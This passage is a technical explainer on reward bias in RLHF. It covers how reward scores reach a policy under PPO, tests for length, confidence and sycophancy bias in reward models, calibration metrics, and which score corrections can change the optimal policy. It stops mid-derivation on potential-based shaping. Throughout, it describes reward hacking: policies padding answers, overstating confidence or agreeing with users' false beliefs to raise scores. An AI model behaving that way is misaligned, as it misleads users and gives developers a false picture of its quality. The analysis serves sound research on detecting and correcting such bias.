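# Correcting reward bias when the reward is calculated, compared with retraining the reward model

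## How a reward score reaches the model being trained

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Developers use it when nobody can write a rule for a good answer but people can tell a better answer from a worse one. People cannot judge every answer the model produces during training, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements. The reward model gives each answer a single number, its score. Training then pushes the language model, called the policy, towards answers that score higher.

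A reward model's score can depend on things other than the quality of the answer. Researchers have found reward models that give extra credit for length, Markdown formatting or high stated confidence (a number in the answer that rates how likely it is to be correct). A policy trained on such scores tends to write longer answers, use more Markdown or state higher confidence. One remedy is to adjust the score before the training algorithm uses it, leaving the reward model unchanged, and the other is to retrain the reward model. How much either remedy can achieve depends on how the score reaches the policy.

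### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, set out the pipeline that later recipes build on. The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which people wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts and a pretrained language model was trained to reproduce such answers. The resulting model was the starting point for the policy.

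Next come the comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every ranking breaks down into pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. The reward model is typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model whose last layer outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next word. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ for a prompt $x$:

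$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

When both responses have the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The loss rises to 2.13 if the rejected response scores 2 points higher.

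Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between scores matters, because adding the same constant to every score does not change any probability. Scores therefore have no natural zero. The InstructGPT team had to choose one, so they shifted the scores to make the labellers' own demonstrations average 0.

The loss has no separate term for quality either. It falls whenever the chosen response gets the higher score, whatever the reason, so if the chosen responses also tend to be longer, giving longer responses higher scores is an easy way to reduce it. Scores are useful but only roughly reflect what people want, partly because the judgements behind the pairs are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) replicated an earlier summarisation project,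 and its reward models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters picked the summary that people preferred in 63%, 67% and 69% of held-out pairs.

### One response through the reward-calculation step

In the last stage the policy writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the policy. The classic choice of algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. A policy that maximised the score alone could exploit the reward model's errors, so the usual objective, in the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, includes a deduction called the KL penalty:

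$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) \big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probabilities of the policy $\pi_\theta$ have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026. By then, RLHF was one part of a longer training process that also included reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

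Between the scoring of a response and the update lies the reward-calculation step. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and PPO needs a reward for each of them, whereas the reward model has produced one number for the whole response. The convention, which *Back to Basics* (2024) describes, is to place the score on the token that marks the end of the response and to give all other tokens only their share of the KL penalty. Writing $s$ for the score that enters the calculation, $t$ for a token's position and $T$ for the last position, the reward is

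$$r_t = \begin{cases} s - \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big) & \text{if } t = T \\ -\beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\big) & \text{if } t < T \end{cases}$$

where each probability is conditional on the prompt and the tokens so far. On a single token the gap between the logarithms can be negative, which turns the deduction into a small bonus, but on average over the policy's own responses it is a cost.

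PPO then uses a value model to estimate, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The value model is commonly a separate network that starts from the reward model's weights. The return is the actual reward summed from that token to the end of the response. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) defines the advantage as the return minus the value estimate. The update makes the token more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

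This example uses an invented four-token response with a score of 2.00 and sets $\beta$ to 0.05, a common value. The last column shows the result if a correction lowers the score by 0.60, to 1.40.

| Token | Log-probability gap | KL deduction | Reward | Return | Value estimate | Advantage | Advantage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
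| 2 | 1.0 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 1.92 | 1.60 | 0.32 | −0.28 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 0.17 | −0.43 |
| 4 (end) | 0.4 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 1.90 | 0.08 | −0.52 |

PPO makes all four tokens more likely without the correction and less likely with it. The correction changes only $s$, not the reward model, the KL deductions or the update rule. It also doesn't distinguish between tokens, so if the 0.60 was a penalty for needless length, it penalizes the useful words as much as the padding.

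Real implementations smooth this calculation. The standard method, generalised advantage estimation, uses a parameter $\lambda$ to mix short-range and long-range comparisons. The table corresponds to $\lambda = 1$. At the more usual 0.95, the direct effect of a changed score shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so less than 1% of it remains 100 tokens earlier. In a long response, a correction therefore affects the early tokens mostly through the value model, once that model has learned to predict the corrected totals.

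The limit on update size applies to the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the policy wrote the response. With the typical setting of 0.2, the objective gives no further incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage once that probability has risen by more than 20%. Lambert notes that PPO on language models often runs with a single update per batch of responses. In that case, the ratio is still 1 when the update is calculated, so the limit never applies and the KL penalty is the main restraint on the policy.

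Adjusting the score at this step is already routine. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes a rule that replaces the score with −1 whenever a response lacks an end marker, because the reward model never learned to score unfinished text. Other algorithms also allow corrections before they process the scores further. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does not use a value model, samples several responses to one prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and, in its standard form, divides by their standard deviation. The scores can be corrected before GRPO averages them.

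### Quality, bias and the places to act

Reward bias is the part of a score that depends on an attribute of the response other than its quality. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write this as a sum:

$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x))$$

Here $x$ is a prompt together with a response, $r^*$ is the score the response deserves, $c$ is any attribute measurable as a number, and $b$ is the amount that the attribute adds to or subtracts from the reward.

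For length, $c$ can be the number of characters. Suppose a reward model gives 1.0 to a 200-character answer and 1.6 to a 1,000-character answer, and length bias adds 0.001 per character. The bias then accounts for 0.2 of the short answer's score and 1.0 of the long one's. Subtracting it leaves 0.8 and 0.6, so the short answer is better even though its raw score was lower.

We can observe only the sum of $r^*$ and $b$. To separate them, Huang and colleagues assume that true quality does not vary with the attribute on average across the data, so they treat any trend of the score with length as bias. This is a strong assumption, because a full answer to a hard question often needs more words. When it does, subtracting the whole trend also subtracts some of the quality.

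Stated confidence makes it harder to separate the score into quality and bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached different confidence numbers to otherwise identical responses. The reward models consistently scored the version with the higher number higher, whether people had chosen or rejected the response. Yet the number is relevant to quality, since a 9 out of 10 after a right answer is more useful than a 2. The bias is the part of the score that rewards a 9 whether the answer is right or wrong. Deleting the number before scoring would remove this bias, but the score would then give the policy no incentive to state its confidence accurately.

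PPO raises the total reward without access to the two parts of the sum, so if padding an answer is easier than improving it, PPO will raise the total by increasing $b$. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward model's score goes up while real quality stays the same or falls. A typical case, according to Lambert, is a verbose, confident-sounding response that scores well without being more helpful.

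Developers can change the reward model and its data, the reward calculation, or the policy-update algorithm. Leng and colleagues' PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on responses with confidence numbers attached, while their PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its score during training. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists methods that change the algorithm by restricting optimisation to regions where the reward model is reliable, or by filtering out responses with unreliable scores.

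Some methods fit more than one of these groups. Fu and colleagues classify the method of Huang and colleagues as robust reward modelling, although it changes only scores that a reward model has already given. Classified by where it acts, it is a score correction, meaning any change to the reward model's score after scoring and before the model being trained is updated.

### Measuring calibration

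A correction for length should produce better answers. A correction for stated confidence should also improve calibration. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines a model as calibrated if its predictions with probability $p$ come true in a share $p$ of cases. For example, answers with a stated confidence of 8 out of 10 should be right 80% of the time.

The usual summary figure is expected calibration error (ECE), the main metric in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). One sorts the answers into bins of equal width by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

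$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Lower is better.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives a confidence of 0.9 to five answers, of which four are right, and 0.6 to the other five, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, and the two groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average, 0.15.

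The other common figure, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer in 2, and the two tie in 10. The AUC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

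Suppose the model gives the same ten answers but writes 0.6 every time. Six of the ten are right, so confidence equals accuracy in the only occupied bin and the ECE is zero. Every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5. The ECE is perfect, but the model's confidence doesn't help a user tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Conversely, if the model wrote 0.4 after each right answer and 0.1 after each wrong one, the AUC would be 1 and the ECE 0.40.

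Leng and colleagues report a result close to the constant case. They had the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B answer science exam questions from SciQ directly, without written reasoning. After ordinary PPO, its ECE was 0.097 and its AUC was 0.550. After PPO-M, the ECE improved to 0.011, but the AUC fell to 0.509. Accuracy was about 89% both times. A model that wrote 9 out of 10 after nearly every answer would produce much the same figures. ECE alone therefore doesn't show whether a method taught the policy to recognise its mistakes or only to state lower confidence.

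"Calibration" has at least three meanings in this literature. Huang and colleagues use "reward calibration" to mean estimating the bias in a reward model's scores and removing it, which need not involve any stated confidence. Leng and colleagues use the same phrase for changing rewards so that the policy's stated confidence fits its accuracy. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* calls a reward model well calibrated if the gap between two scores correctly predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. A reward model could be well calibrated in this last sense, or lose its length bias entirely, while the policy still rated its confidence 10 out of 10 after wrong answers.

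## Testing a reward model for bias before correcting it

To correct a reward model's scores, developers need to know the direction and size of its bias, which they can estimate before training by scoring a fixed set of responses. If the model already gives long answers lower scores, for example, a length penalty makes the problem worse. Researchers have published such tests for stated confidence, length and agreement with the user. Each test requires a way to measure the attribute, and a correction requires measuring it the same way in every response during training.

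### Adding a confidence score to a finished response

Leng and colleagues built their test on RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with a chosen and a rejected response. Before each prompt, they added an instruction to answer and then rate confidence from 0 to 10. They then added a line such as "Confidence: 8" to the responses, with a random whole number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or from 0 to 3 for low. Under each of four conditions, they counted how often the chosen response scored higher and how often the rejected one did.

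| Condition | Responses compared | Desired winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Chosen and rejected, no ratings | Chosen | Mostly chosen |
| Reversed | Chosen with low rating, rejected with high rating | Chosen | Many more wins for rejected |
| Chosen only | The same chosen response with high and low ratings | High rating | High rating |
| Rejected only | The same rejected response with high and low ratings | Low rating | High rating |

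The "rejected only" condition is the most informative because a high rating suits a good response but not a poor one. However, a rejected response isn't always wrong. Leng and colleagues noticed that the two responses in one mathematics dataset often reached the same answer in different ways, in which case a low rating on the rejected one would be a mistake.

All the reward models tested favoured high confidence ratings, some much more than others. The bias was weaker without the instruction that asks for a rating, perhaps because the instruction explains the scale. The test with the instruction is the relevant one for a developer who plans to ask for confidence ratings during training.

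Leng and colleagues also compared two published models before and after preference training. They used a Llama3-8B model trained with PPO and Tulu-2-7B trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the models' ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training but were mostly near the top afterwards. The same shift appeared on five other datasets.

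This is consistent with the insertion test but doesn't prove that the reward model caused the shift. Their own training runs provide stronger evidence. When they added requests for confidence to some of the PPO prompts and left the reward model uncorrected, Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.22, compared with 0.17 after PPO without those requests.

Inserting a rating takes one line of code, but a parser is needed to read the ratings that a policy writes. Leng and colleagues' parser looked for digits after the word "Confidence:" and retried up to ten times. If that failed, it added "Confidence:" and let the model complete the line. This worked for nearly all responses.

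### Correlating scores with length

Testing for length bias requires only a character count for each response. Huang and colleagues measured Spearman's rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench. This statistic compares the order of the responses by length with their order by score. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if they are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The absolute correlation between score and response length averaged 0.293 across 33 reward models. Some of these models gave longer responses lower scores, so the average measures how closely scores follow length in either direction, not how much a typical reward model favours length. The same test works for formatting if headers, lists and bold text are counted instead of length.

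Huang and colleagues also varied the length of answers deliberately, to calculate a measure called gameability. They prompted five language models in three ways: normally, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be concise but complete. The reward model scored the answers against those of a fixed baseline model, which gave three win rates per language model. Gameability is the normalised variance of the three win rates, averaged over the five language models. It is zero if the instructions make no difference to the win rates.

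Eight of the ten top-ranked reward models tested had high gameability. The same eight did badly on a set of response pairs designed to expose length bias. The correlation between gameability and accuracy on that set was −0.879, but the set had only 17 examples. Asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, so some of the change in win rates may be justified.

### Why a correlation does not prove bias

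A correlation between reward and length shows bias only if longer answers are no better on average, which has to be checked separately. The correlation can also mislead when it is calculated across different prompts. Suppose an easy question has answers of 100 and 200 characters that score 1.0 and 0.9, and a hard question has answers of 900 and 1,000 characters that score 2.0 and 1.9. The rank correlation across all four answers is 0.6, yet the shorter answer to each question scores higher. Training in effect compares answers to the same prompt, so this reward model would push the policy towards shorter answers.

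Pooling all prompts can give a very different correlation from measuring within each prompt. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average absolute correlation of 0.316 over five reward models with all prompts pooled. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.10 measured within each prompt, also for five reward models and on AlpacaEval prompts.

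A better test holds quality fixed and changes only the attribute. Fein and colleagues did this with school mathematics questions, whose answers they could check. For each question they generated a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a correct answer more than twice as long. Without length bias, a reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long.

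All five reward models failed this test, but in different directions. An older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, and picked the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer ones did worse when the correct answer was long, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above it. Fein and colleagues link the newer models' errors to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

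Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues describe as overcorrected, but on RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, its scores correlated positively with length (+0.267). A developer who saw only that correlation would subtract the upward trend and further penalise the long correct answers that the reward model already undervalues. Its length bias may differ between mathematics and other tasks, in which case a single length correction would be wrong for at least one of them.

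Most prompts have no answer key, so other researchers use human judgements as the standard. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a test in which a language model rewrites a response to add more of one feature, such as jargon. Rewriting can change other things too, so the language model also rewrites the version without the feature. The skew rate is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is how often the reward model and most human judges prefer different versions. A high skew rate is not evidence of bias if people also like the feature.

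*BiasReducer* (2026) uses existing human choices instead. Its benchmark contains pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the other response is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. These pairs can reveal a bias towards length and formatting, but not a bias towards short answers, because the shorter response is always the right choice.

A reward model can also pick the wrong response because it lacks the knowledge to judge. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) separated such errors from bias by counting only pairs that the model had judged correctly before they added a misleading attribute. They tested seven reward models and eleven language models that write out their judgements, and found substantial biases that varied widely between models.

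### Comparing rewards for agreement and correction

Sycophancy, in the narrow sense of agreeing with a user's false belief, allows a more exact analysis. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a given reward model will increase it. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let $k = 1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. A larger $k$ means stronger optimisation. The policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{kr}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For any one prompt, the change in the rate of agreement is then

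$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(A,\, e^{kr}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{kr}\big]}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the covariance is positive. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the covariance equals

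$$p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{kr}$ over agreeing and correcting responses. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model almost never agrees. Even a badly biased reward model then has little agreement to amplify.

When $k$ is small, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, so $m_1 - m_0$ is close to $k$ times the mean gap, which is the difference between the average scores of the two groups. Under weak optimisation, the sign of the mean gap is enough to predict the direction of change.

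Under strong optimisation, rare responses with very high scores can matter more than the average scores. In an example of the kind Shapira and colleagues give, half of the starting model's responses agree with the user, and all of these score 1. The other half correct the user. Of these, 95% score 0 and 5% score 5, an average of 0.25, so the mean gap is 0.75 in favour of agreement. Under weak optimisation ($k = 0.1$), the rate of agreement rises from 50% to 51.7%, as the gap predicts. Under stronger optimisation ($k = 1$), it falls to 24.5%, because the few corrections that score 5 become much more likely. Rare, high-scoring responses that agree with the user can likewise increase agreement even when the mean gap favours correction.

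A KL coefficient of 0.05 corresponds to $k = 20$, which is large for scores on this scale, although a PPO run that stops early does not reach the optimum. Developers can compare $m_1$ and $m_0$ directly at the $k$ they intend to use. However, a few high scores dominate these averages, so reliable estimates need many responses.

To find out how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with instructions to support the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with three open reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

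The mean gap favoured agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, an average over the whole set could hide the bias toward agreement on the others. Some of the gap may come from style, because the instruction to support the user can also produce warmer or more assertive text. Shapira and colleagues did not control for tone or length.

The sign of the gap predicted how selection changed the rate of agreement. They divided the prompts by sign, sampled $N$ responses to each from a different language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on prompts whose gap favoured agreement and less common on the others. They also found more sycophancy in a published PPO model than in the model it started from. This is weaker evidence about the test, because they had not trained the PPO model themselves on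 the reward models they measured.

In this experiment, the instructions determined which responses counted as agreeing. A policy's own responses don't come with these labels, so applying the test to them, or penalising agreement during training, requires a detector. This can be a language model acting as judge, a small trained classifier or a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The detector will make mistakes, because users often only imply what they believe and a response can endorse a belief without saying so. The policy can learn to exploit these mistakes.

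### Audits of newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, and three others near the top. In a variant of the insertion test, they added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to the correct answer to each question and recorded which version scored highest. They then correlated that version's confidence level with whether the reward model could pick out the correct answer. A high correlation means that the model rewards confidence mainly on questions it gets right. To test for sycophancy, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that the reward model had answered correctly.

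| Reward model | Correlation of best-scoring confidence level with correctness | Favoured the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 58% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 43% |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 63% |

A reward model that does well on one test may not do well on the other. AllenAI-Llama-8B has the second-best correlation but is almost as sycophantic as the much older DeBERTa model.

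The five models agreed more closely on hedging. All of them scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". Putting the same phrase before the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. By contrast, *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for analysing reward models, reports that a Skywork model scored confident versions lower, while ArmoRM, one of the models Leng and colleagues tested, scored them higher. Those results come from two pairs of responses, too few to weigh against Fein and colleagues' results.

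Replacing human judgements with AI judgements does not reliably remove sycophancy either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between responses, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The researchers then fitted a reward model with a separate weight for each criterion. The weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it.

Testing attributes one at a time can miss links between them. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore also favour replies that agree with the poster.

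They also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction will work in training, even if the true quality of every response is known. With the same test results, a correction can succeed, shift the model to another bias or reduce quality, depending on the model that training starts from. They recommend optimising at least two different starting models against the corrected reward, by training or by best-of-$N$ selection, and measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the resulting responses.

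## What a change to the score can and cannot change in the trained model

Whether a correction works in training depends partly on the starting model, but some corrections cannot fix a misranked pair of responses with any starting model. A formula for the policy that maximises the score minus the KL penalty shows which corrections can fix such a pair.

### The policy that training aims for

For one prompt $x$, a policy gives each possible response $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The objective is then a sum over responses:

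$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. To find the maximum under this constraint, *Learning When to Think* (2026) uses a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. This standard method adds $\lambda\big(\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) - 1\big)$ to the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each probability to zero:

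$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y \mid x)$ gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every response. That factor has to make the probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

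This is the reweighting behind the earlier analysis of sycophancy, with $k = 1/\beta$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this is the only maximum by rewriting the objective as

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so every other policy does worse.

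*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

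Scores affect the optimal policy only through score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a correction changes that policy only if it changes those differences.

### Four kinds of correction

Suppose a starting model gives three responses to a prompt with equal probability. They score 2, 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Padding accounts for 1.5 of the first response's score, which should be only 0.5, so the second response is the best. The table shows the optimal policy after each of four corrections. Some rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding.

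| Correction | Scores | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Prompt shift: subtract 1 from every score | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Rescaling: halve every score | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |
| Increasing transform: apply a sigmoid centred at 1 | 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.41, 0.33, 0.26 |
| Attribute term: subtract 1.5 for the padding | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 |

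**Prompt shifts** add the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, though the amount can differ between prompts. A prompt shift multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, which cancels. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences. Subtracting a fixed number is a prompt shift, and so is subtracting the prompt's average score or the score of one reference response, so none of these can remove a bias by itself.

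**Rescaling** multiplies every score by a positive number $a$. Since $ar/\beta = r/(\beta/a)$, this has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing $\beta$ by $a$. For example, halving the scores is the same as doubling the KL coefficient. Both changes weaken the effects of padding and real quality, and the padded response remains the most likely.

Optimising a reward model less strongly can limit reward hacking even if the model's errors remain. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in PPO training, the policy scored lower on the reward model, but a judge model preferred its responses more often. Both runs used the same reward model, so the gain came from optimising its errors less strongly.

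The unit of a reward model's scores is arbitrary too, so the same $\beta$ can have very different effects with two reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) measured how much occupational stereotypes change a score. The average absolute change was 26.975 points for the reward model Eurus-RM-7B and 0.002 for another. Most of this difference may only reflect the models' scales. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, a gap of 0.002 multiplies the odds between two responses by 1.04, while a gap of 27 makes one response almost certain.

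**Increasing transforms** give higher scores higher values, so they keep the order of the scores but can change the gaps between them. The sigmoid in the example, which resembles Fu and colleagues' preference-as-reward method, shrinks the gaps of 1 between neighbouring scores to 0.23. It shrinks the gaps between higher scores much more. For example, scores of 5 and 4 become 0.98 and 0.95. The policy therefore has little to gain from raising a score that is already high, whether through real improvements or padding.

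Although an increasing transform can't reverse a misranked pair, it can change how common an attribute becomes across all responses. In the earlier example, based on Shapira and colleagues' analysis, training at a $\beta$ of 1 reduced the rate of agreement from 50% to 24.5%, because a few corrections scored 5 while every agreeing response scored 1. Capping all scores at 2 keeps the responses in the same order, but training then raises the rate of agreement to 67%. The cap removes most of the advantage of the few excellent corrections, so a transform meant to limit reward hacking can increase sycophancy.

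**Attribute terms** depend on something in the response, such as its length, its stated confidence or whether it agrees with the user. Only this kind of correction can change the order of two responses to the same prompt and so repair a misranking. The rule that gives −1 to a response without an end marker is also an attribute term.

In the example, the padded response scores 1 point more than the best one, so the correction must exceed 1 to change their order. Subtracting 0.8 gives the padded, best and worst responses probabilities of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14, so the padded response is still the most likely. Subtracting 2.5 gives 0.14, 0.63 and 0.23. The best response is now the most likely, but the padded response has fallen below the worst one, even though it deserves a higher score than the worst one.

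An attribute term also has no effect on the optimum if the attribute doesn't vary among the responses a policy might give to a prompt. For example, if those responses all have the same length, a length penalty changes all their scores by the same amount.

Even a perfect attribute term does not remove a preference that the starting model has. Suppose the starting probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of equal. With the corrected scores of 0.5, 1 and 0, the optimal policy still gives the padded response a probability of 0.78. The corrected reward no longer favours padding, but at this $\beta$ the reward for quality is too weak to outweigh the starting model's preference for it.

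The same classification applies to best-of-$N$ selection, which samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. Prompt shifts, rescaling and strictly increasing transforms never change which response is kept, but an attribute term can. Best-of-$N$ can therefore be used to test an attribute term with little compute, but not to find out what the other corrections do in PPO.

### Potential-based shaping

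An older theory in reinforcement learning describes changes to a reward that leave the optimal policy unchanged. Researchers often add rewards for intermediate progress, because a learner rewarded only at the end may take a very long time to find that reward. These additions can teach unintended behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

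In Klassen's simplified version, the learner loses 1 point for every step and gets a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward then gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the learner gains 1 point each time it goes back and forth. Taking the bonus back when the learner retreats fixes this. A step back then loses 4 points, so going back and forth loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

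Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state the learner can be in. When the learner moves from state $h$ to state $h'$, the added reward is

$$F(h,h') = \gamma\,\Phi(h') - \Phi(h)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any potential. The theorem also has a converse, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states with its conditions. If nothing is known about how the environment behaves or what it rewards, no other kind of added reward for moving between states guarantees this, apart from simple shifts and positive rescaling of the whole reward.

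In the classical theory, which has no KL penalty, doubling every reward does not change which policy earns the most. In RLHF, doubling the scores leaves the KL penalty the same size, so the scores count for more relative to the penalty.

To apply the theorem to a language model, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the prompt and the tokens written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. RLHF typically uses no discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1. Let $h_0$ be the prompt and $h_t$ the prompt followed by the first $t$ tokens. Over a response of $T$ tokens, the additions sum to

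$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1})\big] = \Phi(h_T) - \Phi(h_0) = -\Phi(h_0)$$

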